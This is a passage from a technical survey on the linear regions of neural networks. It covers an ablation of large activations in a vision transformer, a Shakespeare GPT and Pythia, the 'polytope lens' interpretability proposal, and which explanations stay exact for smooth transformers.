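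Fahradyan and colleagues tested for a causal link by setting the largest activations to zero and comparing the effect with that of zeroing the same number of random activations. "Unchanged" is the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack.

| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Unchanged | Nearby boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (tiny) | none | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
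| | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| GPT on Shakespeare | none | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

The number of nearby boundaries rose in all three models, so the large values seem to keep units away from zero. In the fully connected network, zeroing the dominant value entering the last layer raised the number of regions in a two-dimensional slice from 3,083 to 4,558.

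The link to robustness is less certain. Zeroing the largest values also damaged the models' accuracy, whereas zeroing random ones hardly affected it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of nearby boundaries from general damage. A better control would do equal damage without moving the boundaries. Even the intact Pythia model kept only 6.6% of its predictions under attack.

The word "boundary" also doesn't strictly apply to Pythia and many other transformers, because they use GELU, a smooth function similar to Swish. GELU bends gradually, with the bend centred on an input of zero, so no formula changes there. The count still shows whether units are in a strongly curved part of the function, but it doesn't give an exact distance within which a linear formula holds.

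### The polytope lens

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), by Sid Black, Lee Sharkey and colleagues, proposed regions as the basic units for understanding what a network represents. Researchers had mostly studied single neurons or directions, meaning particular combinations of neurons. Both can be polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. The paper makes three predictions:

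- A polysemantic direction passes through several groups of regions, each with a single meaning.
- Region boundaries tend to coincide with boundaries between meanings.
- The regions determine where a direction keeps its usual meaning.

In the loan network, for example, moving in the direction of x2 raises the score in region 111 but not in region 101.

Single regions are usually too small to be meaningful on their own, so the proposal treats regions as atoms and groups of them as molecules. REALM similarly clusters activation patterns, but does so to build a simpler predictor.

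The approach doesn't transfer exactly to language models. The 2022 paper includes clusters of text from GPT2-Small, but that model uses GELU, so its regions can only be approximate. Golden cites the proposal for the idea that inputs in one region share a linear map, and argues that this isn't true of transformers. Much of the later work studies directions again, as sparse features like those of Ameisen and colleagues. The thresholds on their features again define a kind of activation pattern, the list of active features, but it describes the replacement model rather than the original model.

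### Which explanations stay exact

The table shows what each substitute can still guarantee.

| | Straight pieces with an error limit | Frozen map | ReLU block inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Decision proved wherever the approximate score is far enough from the threshold | Exact for one input, with no region | Exact for the block |
| Boundary distance | Depends on the chosen pieces | None | Exact, but measured in hidden values |
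| Counterfactual | Upper and lower limits on the distance | A suggestion to test on the model | Exact for the block, but may match no text |

For a smooth network, the distance within which the tangent stays accurate to a chosen tolerance is a useful replacement for the boundary distance. If the second derivative never exceeds M in magnitude in any direction, the tangent is wrong by at most M·r²/2 at distance r. For a single Swish unit and a tolerance of 0.01, this gives a distance of 0.2. Lipschitz certificates for the decision still work, because they require only a limit on how fast the score can change, but useful limits are hard to find for a large transformer.

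Counterfactuals are the one type of explanation that can stay exact for a complete language model, if we measure the change by the number of tokens replaced. There are finitely many possible replacements, and running the model on each one shows whether it produces the desired output. For a prompt of eight tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, checking every replacement of one token takes about a million runs, which is feasible for a small model, but checking every replacement of two tokens would take about 460 billion.
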